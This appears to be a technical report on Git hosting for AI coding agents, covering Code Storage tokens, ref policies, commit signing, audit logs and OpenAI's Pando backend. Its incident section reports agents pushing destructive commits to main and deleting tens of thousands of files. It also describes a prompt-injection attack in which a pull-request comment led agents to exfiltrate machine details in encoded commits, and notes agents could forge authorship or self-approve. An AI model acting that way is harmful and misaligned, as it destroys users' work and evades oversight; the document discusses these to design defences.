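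If the customer leaves out the hash, Code Storage merges into whatever `main` currently is, and may retry automatically if another merge gets in first. *Concurrent Merge Retries* (Duncan, 2026) presents this as a way for many workers to merge into the same branch. Every retry uses the same commit from the agent's branch, so code the agent adds during the retries isn't merged. Code Storage doesn't retry automatically when the target is a public repository backed by GitHub. When a merge fails, the error indicates whether the files conflict, in which case the agent has to edit the code, or the target branch kept changing, in which case the agent can try again later.

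Automatic retries put untested combinations of code into `main`. As in the earlier example of the renamed function, two changes can merge cleanly and still break the program. A more careful customer can first merge `main` into the agent's branch, test the result, and then use `ff_only` to move `main` to exactly the commit that passed. If another agent's work reaches `main` during the tests, the `ff_only` merge fails and the tests have to run again. Each merge therefore takes longer, and only one branch can get through at a time.

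The merge call lets a customer require `main` to be at a certain commit, but it has no such check for the agent's branch. Code Storage merges the newest commit on that branch when the merge begins. If the user approves the login fix at commit F and the agent pushes commit G before the merge begins, the merge will include G. The backend can prevent this by creating a new branch from commit F, giving no agent write access to it, and merging that branch instead.

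### Keeping agent memory in Git

An agent can use the same calls to manage the notes it keeps between sessions. It rarely needs all of its notes, so it can download only part of the repository, such as the `notes` folder.

The expected-commit check prevents agents from overwriting each other's notes if they respond correctly when it fails. Suppose two support agents read the same customer file at commit A. One adds that the customer runs version 3.1 and saves. The other adds that the customer prefers email, and Code Storage refuses its save because the branch has moved. If that agent resends its copy of the file with the new hash, Code Storage will accept it, and the note about version 3.1 will disappear. The agent should load the current file, add its line and save again.

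Agents can also write notes on separate branches and merge them after a preview. Git compares only the text, so notes that contradict each other can merge without a conflict. This happens if one agent writes in one file that refunds need a manager's approval and another writes in a different file that they don't.

A customer can undo a mistake by restoring an earlier commit. Code Storage then creates a new commit with the old files, so both the mistake and its correction stay in the history. But this restores every file in the repository. If an agent saved a false note on Monday and useful ones on Tuesday and Wednesday, restoring Sunday's version removes all three. To remove only Monday's note, the customer has to edit that file and save it normally.

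The limits in a Code Storage credential apply to branches and tags, not file paths. If a company keeps notes about several clients in one repository, an agent that can read one client's folder can read the others. The company has to control access to the folders itself or use a separate repository for each client.

Letta, which makes software for agents with long-term memory, uses Git for memory as Pierre does. It keeps each agent's notes as Markdown files in a local Git repository, according to Letta's *MemFS*. Letta turns this on by default for new agents that use its API.

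### What a commit leaves out

A commit contains only the files that the agent or the backend chose to save. The agent loses its running processes and any edits made after the last save when the sandbox disappears. If the agent had started a web server to try the login form, the replacement sandbox has to start it again.

Installed libraries are usually missing too, because teams tend to leave them out of Git and download them when needed. Mistral warns users of its own coding agent that build artifacts, the files a build generates, disappear with the sandbox unless someone commits them. The agent's conversation with the user is also missing unless the customer's software writes it to a file or keeps it elsewhere.

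Databases can cause more serious problems because they change independently of the code. Suppose the agent renames the column `password` to `password_hash` in a test database and updates the code to match. If a developer then returns to an earlier commit, the old code queries a column that no longer exists. The developer has to reverse the database change separately or restore a backup. Git can't reverse anything the agent did outside the repository, such as sending an email or charging a card.

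Sandbox providers sell tools that preserve more of the environment. Cloudflare (2026) introduced backups of a sandbox directory that include the installed packages, so a later session can skip the clone and the installation. E2B's paused sandboxes keep their files and, by default, their memory and running processes. Neither produces a history that Git can compare and merge, and a saved sandbox generally works only with the provider that made it. A company can use Git and snapshots together if it stores the current commit hash with each snapshot. The agent can then restart quickly from the snapshot. If the snapshot is lost or the provider fails, the backend can build a new sandbox from the commit, reinstall the libraries and restart the web server.

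## How does Code Storage limit what an agent can change?

Each sandbox in the login-form example can save its work because the app builder's backend gave it a temporary credential. That credential also contains the limits on what the agent may do, so the backend has to choose them every time it issues one. Code Storage has no user accounts and no settings page that lists each agent's permissions.

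### Access tokens

The credential is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short, digitally signed text that lists what its holder may do. Signing requires a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The customer keeps the private key on its own servers and registers the public key with Code Storage. The customer's backend can then create a token without contacting Code Storage, which checks the signature when the token arrives with a request.

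A token for session 42 might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `shopbuilder` | The customer whose public keys Code Storage should use |
| `sub` | `session-42-agent` | Who will use the token, for logs |
| `repo` | `users/shop-118` | The repository it covers |
| `scopes` | `git:read`, `git:write` | Permission to read and to write |
| `iat` | 14:00 | Time of issue |
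| `exp` | 15:00 | Time of expiry |

The agent can read these fields because the token is signed but not encrypted. If it changes one, the signature no longer matches and Code Storage rejects the token. A token with read or write access covers only one repository. If the agent tries to access another, it gets the same "not found" reply as for a repository that doesn't exist, so it can't use the token to discover other users' projects.

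An agent with the private key could avoid all these limits by signing its own tokens for any of the customer's repositories, so the key stays in the backend. The token can also leak, because `git clone` normally saves the URL it clones from, including the token, in a configuration file that any program in the sandbox can read.

Unless the programmer sets other values, Pierre's Python SDK creates a URL with read and write access for a year. A shorter lifetime limits the damage from a leak. The documented way to revoke a token is to delete the key that signed it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key. A company that discovers a leak may therefore have to interrupt hundreds of running agents. It can reduce the disruption by using separate keys for different groups of sandboxes.

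Customers can also create restricted keys, which can sign only tokens that last an hour or less and have permissions the customer chose. New keys are unrestricted by default, and the customer has to deselect at least one permission to get the one-hour limit. The permissions don't limit which repositories a key can sign tokens for, so anyone who steals a restricted key that allows writing can sign tokens to write to all of the customer's repositories.

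The backend can issue separate tokens for reading and writing. In Code Storage's guide to replacing a failed sandbox, the clone uses a read-only URL that expires after ten minutes, and pushes use a separate URL.

### Ref policies

A write token with no further limits can change any ref in its repository, including `main`. To narrow this, the backend adds a list of rules, called a ref policy, to the token. Pierre built the feature in stages, starting in April 2026 with a ban on forced pushes to any ref the token could write (Unknwon, *Branch Protections*). It added rules for particular branches in May and signature checks in June.

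Each rule has a pattern and, optionally, one or more operations. Code Storage's *Ref Policies* defines three:

| Operation | What it blocks | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| `no-push` | Every change to the ref, including its creation and deletion | Nothing |
| `no-force-push` | Moving an existing ref to a commit that doesn't descend from its current one | Creating the ref, deleting it and moving it forward |
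| `verify-sig` | Adding commits that lack a valid signature from a registered key | Adding properly signed commits, and deleting the ref |

Code Storage goes down the list until it finds a pattern that matches the ref, applies that rule and ignores the rest. A rule without operations allows the write. The guide's main example has two rules:

1. `agents/*`, with no operations
2. `*`, with `no-push`

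Suppose an agent tries to push to three branches with this token:

| Target | Full name of the ref | First matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agents/fix-1` | `refs/heads/agents/fix-1` | Rule 1 | Allowed |
| `main` | `refs/heads/main` | Rule 2 | Rejected |
| Ephemeral branch `agents/fix-1` | `refs/namespaces/ephemeral/refs/heads/agents/fix-1` | Rule 2 | Rejected |

The order matters. If the developer puts `*` first, it matches every ref, and the agent can't push anywhere.

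Leaving out the second rule is a more dangerous mistake. Code Storage allows any write that matches no rule, so a policy containing only `agents/*` blocks nothing, and the agent can still push to `main`. The developer may not notice, because pushes to `agents/fix-1` work as expected.

The ephemeral branch was rejected because Code Storage treats a pattern that doesn't begin with `refs/` as the name of a normal branch, so `agents/*` doesn't cover ephemeral branches under `agents/`. This mistake is easy to find here because the agent's first push fails, but it is harder to find in a policy that lists what to forbid. If a developer bans forced pushes on `sessions/*` and the sessions use ephemeral branches, the rule matches nothing and the agent can rewrite its branch freely. The developer has to write the full pattern, `refs/namespaces/ephemeral/refs/heads/sessions/*`.

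`no-force-push` also doesn't stop an agent from replacing a branch's history if the agent is allowed to delete the branch and create it again. `no-push` prevents this but also blocks ordinary work. A company that needs to keep an agent's earlier commits can have the backend tag them and use a final `*` rule to stop the agent from changing tags.

The same token works for Git and the HTTP API, and the rules apply to both. An agent that can't push to `main` therefore can't get around the restriction by copying the token out of the URL and calling `merge()` with `main` as the target.

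### Rules on the token and rules on the repository

In Code Storage, a ref policy applies only to requests made with the token that contains it. GitHub keeps branch rules in the repository's settings, so a rule against direct pushes to `main` applies to everyone who doesn't have permission to bypass it, whichever credential they use. Code Storage's approach lets two agents in one repository have different limits, and an app builder with millions of repositories doesn't have to configure each one. But every piece of software that issues tokens has to include the right rules.

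Suppose the app builder limits its agents' tokens, but an old script creates a one-year token with no policy, and an attacker finds it in a log. The attacker can rewrite or delete branches, including `main`, in the one repository that token covers. The limits on the other tokens don't prevent this, and Code Storage has no repository-wide branch protection setting that would.

On GitHub, a rule on `main` would still apply to an ordinary user's leaked token. But the attacker could change any branch the rules don't protect, and some GitHub tokens can access every repository their owner can. An administrator's token may let the attacker bypass the rules or turn them off. If the host has another weakness, even a narrow token can be enough to take over a repository. Huang's *Coding Agent Security* describes such an attack, which used a stolen GitHub Copilot token limited to the repository it took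 over. GitHub has since fixed the flaw.

Neither arrangement stops someone with a read token from copying the code. A rule on the repository is the safer default for important branches, because it still applies when someone forgets about it. Code Storage customers can get part of the same protection by creating all tokens through one small service that always adds a final `*` rule.

### Signed commits

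A customer can require every new commit on a branch to be signed. A developer signs commits with a private OpenPGP or SSH key, and the customer registers the matching public key with Code Storage. These keys are separate from the ones that sign tokens. *Commit Signing Verifications* (Unknwon, 2026) introduced the `verify-sig` operation, which rejects commits that are unsigned, signed with an unknown key or carrying a tampered signature. If any commit fails the check, Code Storage rejects the whole push.

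Commits made through the API can't pass a signature check. A signature is part of the commit and requires a private key. When a program calls `createCommit()` or `merge()`, Code Storage builds the commit on its own servers, where it has only the customer's public keys. Code Storage's *Commit Signing* therefore warns customers not to use these calls on a branch that requires signatures. The warning makes no exception for fast-forward merges, which create no new commit. The safe method is for a trusted machine to fetch the agent's work, merge it with Git, sign any unsigned commits and push the result.

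The value of the signature depends on where the private signing key is. If it is in the sandbox, the agent can sign anything it writes, and so can malicious code running there. If the backend signs only after the tests pass and a reviewer approves, the signature is evidence that the code went through those steps. The agent's commits are usually unsigned, so the backend would have to squash them into one signed commit or sign new versions of them, which changes their hashes.

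When someone creates a branch that requires signatures, Code Storage checks every commit in the branch's history, so a company that starts signing commits in December can't create such a branch from a project with unsigned commits from June. On an existing branch, Code Storage checks only the commits that a push adds, so the same company could still start requiring signatures on `main`.

Removing a key has a similar effect. If a company deletes a departed developer's key, the developer's old commits stay on their branches but would fail the check on a new protected branch. GitHub, by contrast, stores a permanent record when it first verifies a signature, so the commit stays verified after the key is gone, according to its *About commit signature verification*.

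The guide suggests combining `verify-sig` with `no-force-push` to protect a branch's history. Neither operation prevents a token holder from deleting the branch, so an agent that doesn't need to change `main` should have `no-push` there instead.

### Author names, notes and logs

After a mistake, a company needs to find out which agent made it. The author name in a commit is weak evidence, because whoever creates the commit can enter any name. In Code Storage's sandbox examples, the setup commands set the author to "AI Agent", and the agent could change it to the chief engineer's name with one more command. Signatures help only partly, because signing keys belong to the whole organization and the documented checks don't compare the author's name with the key's owner.

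The `sub` field in the token is more reliable because the backend sets it and the agent can't change it without breaking the signature. Code Storage's *Authentication & Security* describes it as an identity for logging. It is useful only if the backend gives each agent or session its own value. If every token contains `backend`, a reader of the logs can't use the field to tell agents or sessions apart.

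Customers can also record decisions in Git notes attached to commits. Code Storage's *Git notes* suggests using them for build results, review status or an agent's verdict on a change. Each kind of note can have its own ref, such as `refs/notes/reviews` or `refs/notes/agents/verdicts`.

A note alone doesn't prove approval, because anyone who can write to its ref can delete it and create another in its place. Ref policies also apply to notes, so the backend can let an agent write verdicts but not reviews. The final `*` in the two-rule policy above blocks all notes. A policy that only forbids pushes to `main` still allows them, so an agent could attach "approved" to its own commit. If the company's merge program accepts that note as approval, the agent can get its commit into `main` without pushing there.

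To have an independent record, the company needs logs that its agents can't edit. Pierre Computer Company advertises "fine-grained audit logs" on its product page but doesn't specify there what they contain. *Otel Analytics Endpoint* (Ownbey, 2025) introduced a monitoring endpoint from which customers can also collect data on reads, writes, diffs and syncs in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such data. Pierre designed the endpoint mainly to show speed and errors, so a customer should check that its data identifies the token and the affected ref before relying on it in an investigation.

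An older edition of GitHub's *Audit logging*, written for companies that run GitHub on their own servers, lists what the system records for each push, including who pushed, to which branch, from which network address, whether the push was forced, and the commit hashes before and after. After a forced push, an administrator can use the earlier hash to restore the branch if the commit still exists. GitHub's *Identifying audit log events performed by an access token* explains how a large customer can find everything done with a leaked token.

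### When agents damaged repositories

Karakun's *Coding agent pushed deletion to main* (2026), a developer's first-hand account, describes a mistake that branch rules could have contained. A Claude agent imported a module, reverted a commit, committed the result and pushed it to `main`. Each command was ordinary, but together they emptied two repositories and started a production deployment. The developer had relied on the model's judgment and on a classifier that screens for dangerous commands, but neither prevented the mistake.

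The two-rule policy would have rejected the push to `main`. The agent could still have pushed the deletion to a branch under `agents/`, where a reviewer would have seen a diff that removed every file. A ban on forced pushes wouldn't have helped, because a revert adds a new commit and needs only a normal push. Signature checks would have helped only if the agent had no access to a registered signing key.

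Two weeks later, in another repository, Claude amended a commit and tried to push it with `--force-with-lease`, which overwrites a branch only if the branch is still where the sender last saw it. The branch had moved, so Git refused the push. `no-force-push` would have blocked it even if the branch had not moved.

*When an Agent Deletes Itself*, a post on the blog timetobuildbob, reports a different problem from March 2026. An agent pushed a destructive commit, and a person force-pushed the branch back to an earlier one. The agent's next session still had the bad commit in its local copy and pushed it again. `no-force-push` would have allowed this too, because the bad commit descended from the one the person had restored, so the second push only moved the branch forward. `no-push` on that branch would have stopped both of the agent's pushes. The blog's solution was a set of Git hooks, which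 are scripts that run on the agent's machine before a commit or push. Hooks help prevent accidents, but an agent can skip them with a Git option, which it can't do with a check on the server.

Branch rules have no effect on files outside the server. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted about 48,000 files. The developer's own count was 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* on the French site Developpez. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported that the agent was rebuilding a test environment for software that analyses stock-options data. The environment contained junctions, which are Windows links to folders elsewhere, and the agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project.

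The deletion also destroyed the project's Git history, which Git stores as ordinary files on disk, and the developer had no remote backup. If the developer had regularly pushed to Code Storage, GitHub or any other host, the pushed commits would have survived. The agent's token would also have needed limits to prevent the agent from deleting remote branches by mistake.

The AI Incident Database's *LLM integrated code assistants* includes a similar accident with Codex. In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that a Codex agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. Codex's local sandbox is the protection that matters in that case.

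### What branch rules can't catch

A ref policy limits which refs an agent can write to, but doesn't restrict the contents of its commits. The agent in the login-form example could change the code to accept any password and push it to `agents/fix-1`, and Code Storage would store it like any other commit. The policy also doesn't cover file paths, so the agent could change the deployment settings on that branch as well as the login form. Someone has to find such changes in review before they reach `main`.

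Review may come too late if the customer's software runs the code first. Many companies build and test a branch as soon as they receive the webhook for a push. A malicious build script then runs on the build server, with access to any passwords stored there. Companies should build agents' branches in isolated environments without production credentials.

Ref policies also don't restrict reading. A read token lets its holder clone the whole repository with its history, including a password that someone committed last year and removed the next day. The holder still has the copy after the token expires. The company can limit what a read token exposes by keeping secrets out of Git and putting sensitive projects in separate repositories.

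An agent can also leak data through a branch it is allowed to use. Huang describes an attack from April 2026 that worked on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. The attacker hid instructions in a comment on a pull request. An agent that followed them collected details of the programs running on its machine, encoded them as a disguise and committed them to a new pull request. A firewall that blocks unknown destinations wouldn't stop this, because the agent was pushing to its usual host.

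The attack is easiest in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can read the new branch. In Code Storage, the attacker would also need a read token or another way to see the repository, such as a linked public copy on GitHub. The surest protection is to keep everything sensitive out of the sandbox except the code needed for the task.

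## Why did agents overload OpenAI's Git servers, and how does Pando respond?

Token rules limit where an agent can push, but not how often. In late 2025, the number of pushes and fetches began to overwhelm the servers behind OpenAI's monorepo, the single repository that holds the company's code. *Scaling Git at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Pando, the system the company built to replace those servers. Engineers and agents still use ordinary Git commands, because OpenAI changed only the servers.

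### How agents multiplied the load

OpenAI says the size of its monorepo and the demands on it have grown at a "staggering pace" over the past year. Park Junghwan's *OpenAI Pando* (2026), a detailed Korean account of the post, explains how Codex added to the load. An engineer with several agents has several changes in progress at once, all waiting for continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of new code. Each push starts several CI jobs, and each job fetches the same commit. Development environments and research jobs also fetch and clone the code.

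Suppose an engineer pushes four times a day and each push starts 20 CI jobs, each of which fetches the repository once. The servers handle four pushes and 80 fetches a day. If the engineer instead runs five agents that each push four times a day, the servers handle 20 pushes and 400 fetches a day for the same number of engineers.

As the load grew, fetches and pushes slowed and merges failed. Reliability fell below 90% at one point. If that figure is the share of operations that succeeded, a task that needed a fetch, a push and a merge had only about a 73% chance of completing all three without a failure. Agents usually retry after a failure, which adds requests to already overloaded servers.

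OpenAI had to work out whether the limit was in Git itself or only in how the company served it. It decided to keep Git, partly so that people outside the company could use its improvements to the Git client. Anthropic instead replaced Git for its own code with a system named Scion.

### Replicas and the two bottlenecks

A large Git host keeps several copies of a repository, called replicas, on different servers. If one server fails, the others still have the data. Replicas can also share the work of answering fetches.

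Each replica needs the repository's objects and its refs. Objects are easier to replicate because they never change, so two servers can receive them in a different order and still end up with identical copies. Refs do change, and the replicas have to agree on their values. If two agents try to move the same branch from the same commit to different new commits, every replica has to accept the same agent's update.

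A replica also has to receive a commit's objects before it moves a branch to that commit. Suppose an agent pushes commit L2 to the branch `fix-login`. If a replica moved the branch to L2 before it had L2's objects, anyone who fetched from that replica would get a branch name without the code it refers to.

A simple way to keep refs consistent is to put every write to the repository in one order and have all the replicas follow it. But then unrelated pushes, such as one to `fix-login` and one to `fix-cart`, have to wait for each other. This was OpenAI's bottleneck for writes. Adding replicas doesn't relieve it, since every replica has to take part in every write. The monitoring company Datadog ran into the same problem when it added servers to handle more fetches and found that each write took more work.

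Building packfiles is the bottleneck for reads. An ordinary Git server works out which objects each client lacks and packs them into a packfile for that client. If 20 CI jobs fetch one commit but start from different older versions, the server may have to do this 20 times. Shallow clones reduce the amount of data, but Uber points out that the server still has to list the objects and generate a packfile for every request.

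OpenAI compared two established ways to coordinate writes, three-phase commit and a write-ahead log, before it settled on a third.

### Three-phase commit

Three-phase commit is a procedure that several servers use to make a change together or not at all. "Commit" here is a database term for making a change final, and has nothing to do with a Git commit. One server acts as the coordinator. In the textbook version, a push that moves `fix-login` from L1 to L2 goes through these steps:

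1. The coordinator asks every replica whether it can make the change. Each replica checks that it has L2's objects and that the branch still points to L1, and then votes.
2. If every replica votes yes, the coordinator tells them all to prepare. Each one records that the vote succeeded and confirms this.
3. The coordinator tells the replicas to go ahead, and each moves the branch to L2.

The preparation step protects against a crash of the coordinator. Without it, a replica that had voted yes would have to keep the branch locked until the coordinator came back, because it couldn't determine how the others had voted. With it, the surviving replicas can check each other's state. If one of them has prepared, the vote must have been unanimous, and they can finish the change. If none has, no replica can have moved the branch yet, and they can safely cancel. However, if a network failure splits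 the replicas into two groups, one group may finish the change while the other cancels it.

The coordinator waits for the slowest replica in each of the three rounds, so if a round takes 20 milliseconds, a push takes 60. That is hardly noticeable for one push, but if the repository accepts only one write at a time, 1,000 pushes take a minute.

At this rate, a repository could accept about 1.4 million pushes a day, which is probably more than enough for most companies. But if 1,000 agents push at the same moment and the servers handle their pushes one by one, the average agent waits about 30 seconds.

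OpenAI built its own models of three-phase commit and the write-ahead log while designing Pando, so its comparison doesn't measure GitHub or any other host, whose engineers may have spent years making their version faster. Three-phase commit also doesn't require a single order for the whole repository. A host could vote on separate branches at the same time, but it would then give up the guarantee of a single order, as Pando does.

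### A write-ahead log

A write-ahead log is a list in which a server records each change before making it. Databases use such logs to recover from crashes. After a restart, the server reads the log and completes any change it hadn't finished. Replicas can use a shared log to stay consistent, by applying the same entries in the same order. For a Git repository, part of the log might look like this:

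| Entry | Ref | Old commit | New commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | `fix-login` | L1 | L2 |
| 502 | `fix-cart` | K1 | K2 |
| 503 | `main` | M1 | M2 |

The servers only have to agree on the next entry, which usually takes less communication than three rounds of voting. They can also add a batch of entries in one step. A replica that has been offline for ten minutes can catch up by reading the entries it missed.

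The log also guarantees that readers see the repository in a state that really existed, even if their replica is a few entries behind. A replica that has applied everything up to entry 502 contains the whole repository exactly as it was at that point.

However, all pushes still go through one queue. Suppose the log entries include the pushed files. Agent A pushes 2 GB of test data to `fix-login` as entry 501, and agent B pushes a one-line change to `fix-cart` as entry 502. A replica can't apply agent B's change until it has stored agent A's data, because it has to apply the entries in order. Adding servers doesn't shorten the queue, since each one has to process the same log.

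### How Pando orders writes by branch

Pando keeps the updates to each branch in order but sets no order between branches. OpenNET's Russian report *Компания OpenAI представила Pando, высокопроизводительный бэкенд для Git* (2026) explains that this lets Pando process pushes in parallel and update branches independently without locks. A separate distributed database stores the refs and records which commits and objects each packfile contains.

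OpenAI describes this guarantee as causal consistency, which means that nobody can see a change without the changes it depends on. Different readers can see independent changes in different orders. In Git, L2 depends on its parent L1 and on the files it contains, so a reader who sees L2 must be able to get all of them. L2 doesn't depend on anything in `fix-cart`.

Suppose agents A and B push at the same moment and each push takes 60 milliseconds:

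| | One order for the repository | Pando's order for each branch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A moves `fix-login` from L1 to L2 | Finishes after 60 ms | Finishes after 60 ms |
| Agent B moves `fix-cart` from K1 to K2 | Waits for agent A and finishes after 120 ms | Finishes after 60 ms |

With a thousand agents on a thousand branches, the last push in the single queue would finish after 60 seconds. Pando's limit would be the number of updates the database and network can handle at once, which OpenAI can raise by adding machines.

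The disadvantage is that readers may briefly disagree about the state of the repository. Suppose two CI jobs look at both branches while the pushes are going through:

| What a job sees | `fix-login` | `fix-cart` | Possible with one order, if agent A is first? | Possible in Pando? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither push | L1 | K1 | Yes | Yes |
| Only agent A's push | L2 | K1 | Yes | Yes |
| Only agent B's push | L1 | K2 | No | Yes |
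| Both pushes | L2 | K2 | Yes | Yes |

In Pando, one job may get only agent A's push while the other gets only agent B's, so the order of the pushes appears different to each job. Both jobs will get L2 and K2 if they check again a moment later. Neither can get L2 with some of its files missing, because Pando still preserves the order within a branch.

OpenAI accepts the disagreement in return for parallel pushes, and for most work the disagreement does little harm. For example, a CI job that tests `fix-login` never reads `fix-cart`. Git users also routinely work with slightly old information, such as a clone's record of `origin/main`.

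The weaker guarantee can cause problems for software that compares branches. Suppose a release script moves `main` to M2 and then moves a branch named `release` to the same commit. Since Pando orders each branch's updates separately, a checking program might read the new `release` but the old `main`, and report that the company is about to release unmerged code. A backup program that copies every branch could save a combination that never existed, although each branch would be intact. Such programs can avoid most errors by checking again before raising an alarm, or by passing each other commit hashes instead of branch names.

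Pando can't remove the wait when agents push to the same branch. If agents A and B both try to move `main` from commit M1, the server has to accept one push and reject the other. This limit comes from Git, since B can't build a commit on top of A's until A's commit exists. Agents' work in a monorepo eventually has to reach `main`, so ordering pushes by branch helps more with the many pushes during a task than with the merge at the end.

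### Reusing packfiles

An ordinary Git server builds a packfile for a client, sends it and then discards it. Pando instead keeps the packfiles that clients push and sends the same files to other clients. If agent A pushes a 200 KB packfile and 20 CI jobs need the commit, Pando can send that file 20 times without building a new one. OpenNET reports that Pando stores the packfiles unchanged in shared storage and sends them to clients directly from a cache. This saves the servers a lot of processor time.

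It works only if the other clients can use the packfile agent A pushed, but pushed packfiles are usually incomplete. Before a push, the server sends the client a list of its refs, and the client leaves out objects that the server must already have. In ordinary Git, that list can include every branch in the repository.

Suppose `main` points to M1, and agent A has pushed a branch with one new commit, P. Agent B adds commit Q on top of P and pushes its own branch. If the server's list includes agent A's branch, agent B's packfile contains Q but not P. A CI job with an up-to-date copy of `main` can't use that packfile by itself, because it has never received P.

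To prevent this, Pando shows only the main branch to clients that push:

| What the server shows agent B | What agent B's packfile contains | What a CI job needs before it can use the packfile |
|---|---|---|
| All branches | Q | M1 and P |
| Only `main` | P and Q | M1 |

Every pushed packfile now depends only on the history of `main`, which most of the company's machines already have or can easily get. However, agent B uploads P again, although the server already has it. Similarly, an agent that pushes ten times to one branch may upload its earlier commits repeatedly until they reach `main`. This adds little data for typical source code changes, and one slightly larger upload can save work on dozens of fetches. The tradeoff is worse for an agent that commits large files.

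A CI job may also have an old copy of `main`. Pando's database records what each packfile contains, so the server can look for a set of stored packfiles that covers everything the job lacks. A job that last fetched `main` a day ago might get one packfile with the newer history of `main` and another with agent B's branch.

The selection won't always be exact, so a client may receive some objects it already has. An ordinary server avoids these duplicates by calculating a packfile for each client. Pando can send some duplicates because OpenAI wanted clients to download as fast as their network connections allowed. On a fast internal network, sending an extra 5 MB takes a fraction of a second, which may be less time than the server would need to calculate how to omit it.

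### Merging small packfiles into larger ones

If Pando kept every pushed packfile, a monorepo receiving 10,000 pushes a day would accumulate 70,000 small files in a week. For each new clone, the server would have to find the right files, and the client would then have to download a large share of the total.

Pando therefore combines small packfiles into larger ones in the background, a process called compaction. According to OpenNET, the method resembles a log-structured merge tree (LSM tree), a common design for databases that constantly receive new data. Such a database first writes new data to small files, which is quick. It later merges them into medium-sized files, and those into large ones.

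If Pando merged packfiles ten at a time, 10,000 small packfiles would become 1,000, then 100, then 10, then one. The servers would rewrite each object four times, however many clients fetched it, whereas an ordinary server repeats much of its packing work with every fetch.

Compaction also saves space. If 20 agents edit the same long file in separate pushes, the changed versions are spread over 20 packfiles. Compaction combines them into one packfile, where Git can store most of the versions as differences from other versions.

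A range of packfile sizes is useful because clients need different amounts of history. A new clone downloads everything, so a few large packfiles suit it best. A CI job that lacks only the latest commit would waste time on a packfile containing a year of history. An LSM tree normally keeps recent data in small files and older data in large ones, which suits both clones and CI jobs.

Because the packfiles already exist when a request arrives, the server can start sending data sooner. The delay before the first data arrives (the time to first byte) matters particularly for agents and CI jobs with small fetches, since they may spend longer waiting for the server to start than downloading the code.

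### What changed after the switch

Since OpenAI switched to Pando, the median push time has fallen by about 80%. OpenAI also reports that merges have become more reliable, and all development in its monorepo now runs on Pando.

InfoQ's *OpenAI Scales Git for Coding Agents with Pando* (2026) attributes the faster pushes to handling branches separately and reusing packfiles. Handling branches separately is the more direct explanation, because reusing packfiles mainly speeds up fetches, although it also leaves the servers more capacity for pushes. OpenAI replaced the whole system at once, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much each change contributed.

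The median also doesn't show how long the slowest pushes take. If 5% of pushes still took a minute, the median could be low while many agents ran into timeouts. The comparison also exaggerates Pando's speed advantage over a healthy Git server, because the servers OpenAI replaced were already failing.

Pando sends nearly a petabyte of Git data a day, or about 11.6 GB a second on average. At its peak, it has sent more than 57 TB in one hour, or about 15.8 GB a second, which is less than 40% above the average. If most of the load came from engineers working during the day, the peak would probably be much higher. The even load fits the account that agents, CI and research jobs run around the clock.

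Most of the petabyte is probably the same code sent over and over, since each push can lead to dozens of fetches. A copy of Uber's Go monorepo takes up more than 40 GB on disk, and 25,000 full clones at 40 GB each would add up to a petabyte.

Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Kept Git and Rebuilt Everything Behind It*, concludes that engineering teams need to rethink infrastructure designed for human developers. That is reasonable for companies with thousands of agents in one repository. But a company with 50 engineers and a few hundred agent tasks a day has far fewer simultaneous pushes, and might save more by having its CI jobs clone the code less often.

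### One engineer and a team of agents

OpenAI built Pando with Codex in ten weeks, from the first design to production. According to Park, one engineer designed the system and a team of agents implemented it. Pando began handling production traffic in April 2026, so the work must have started early that year, soon after the old servers ran into trouble. Ten weeks is very fast for a storage system that holds all of a company's code, although it doesn't reflect the cost of running the agents.

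The agents wrote Pando in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. They also used TLA+ and Lean, two tools for checking software designs mathematically. A developer uses TLA+ to describe a system's states and the steps between them. A program can then search the possible orders of those steps for one that breaks a rule. Lean checks mathematical proofs, including proofs that a procedure always has a certain property.

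These tools suit a system like Pando because its worst faults may appear only when several events happen in an unlucky order. For example, if a server moved `fix-login` to L2 and crashed just before recording which packfile contained L2, the branch would point to a commit that no server could find. Ordinary tests might run for months without a crash at that moment. A tool that searches through the possible orders would find the fault quickly if its description of the system included crashes, but the actual code can still differ from that description.

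A Git client calculates the hashes of the objects it receives, so it would normally detect a file damaged by a fault in Pando. Hashes can't restore an object that Pando loses entirely, so the company would have to recover it from a backup or from a machine that had already fetched it.

### What OpenAI has released

OpenAI has not published Pando's source code. OpenNET reports that the company may publish it later and is considering giving outside users access to Pando. Two days after describing Pando, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre, which already sells Git storage to other companies.

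OpenAI has released its changes to the Git client in a public repository and is submitting them to the Git project for inclusion in the standard version. One set of changes extends `packfile-uri`, an existing part of Git's protocol that lets a server send a client the address of a ready-made packfile to download. The extension lets the client download several packfiles and their indexes in parallel. An index lists where each object is in a packfile. The extension is useful for Pando, which may answer a fetch with several stored packfiles.

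Another change, "explicit haves", lets Git more precisely exclude objects the other side already has. Other patches help engineers diagnose network problems and find slow operations.

Anyone can download the patches, and the Git project's maintainers will decide which to accept. The diagnostic patches could help users of any host. Parallel downloads also need server support, so a company whose host builds a new packfile for every fetch would gain little from installing the new client alone.

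According to OpenNET, OpenAI also wants to use Pando to coordinate large groups of agents that change shared code in real time. These agents would read each other's changes much more often than today's agents do. If each agent works on its own branch, Pando can accept their pushes in parallel, but an agent that combines several branches may have to check that it has the latest version of each.

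## How do Code Storage and other Git hosts serve many agents at once?

Pando serves one company and one very busy repository. Code Storage also has busy repositories, but its customers create millions of small ones too. Lovable alone creates 8 million repositories a week, or about 34 million a month, while all of GitHub gains about 24 million a month, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. Many of Lovable's repositories probably hold apps that somebody described once and never opened again. A Git host for agents has to store millions of idle repositories cheaply and respond quickly when hundreds of agents use the same repository.

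### How Code Storage keeps its replicas consistent

Code Storage keeps several replicas of a repository and accepts a push only if a quorum of them, usually a majority, confirms it. Pierre Computer Company calls the design "spoke-like", after GitHub's replication system, Spokes, and says its team includes former GitHub employees.

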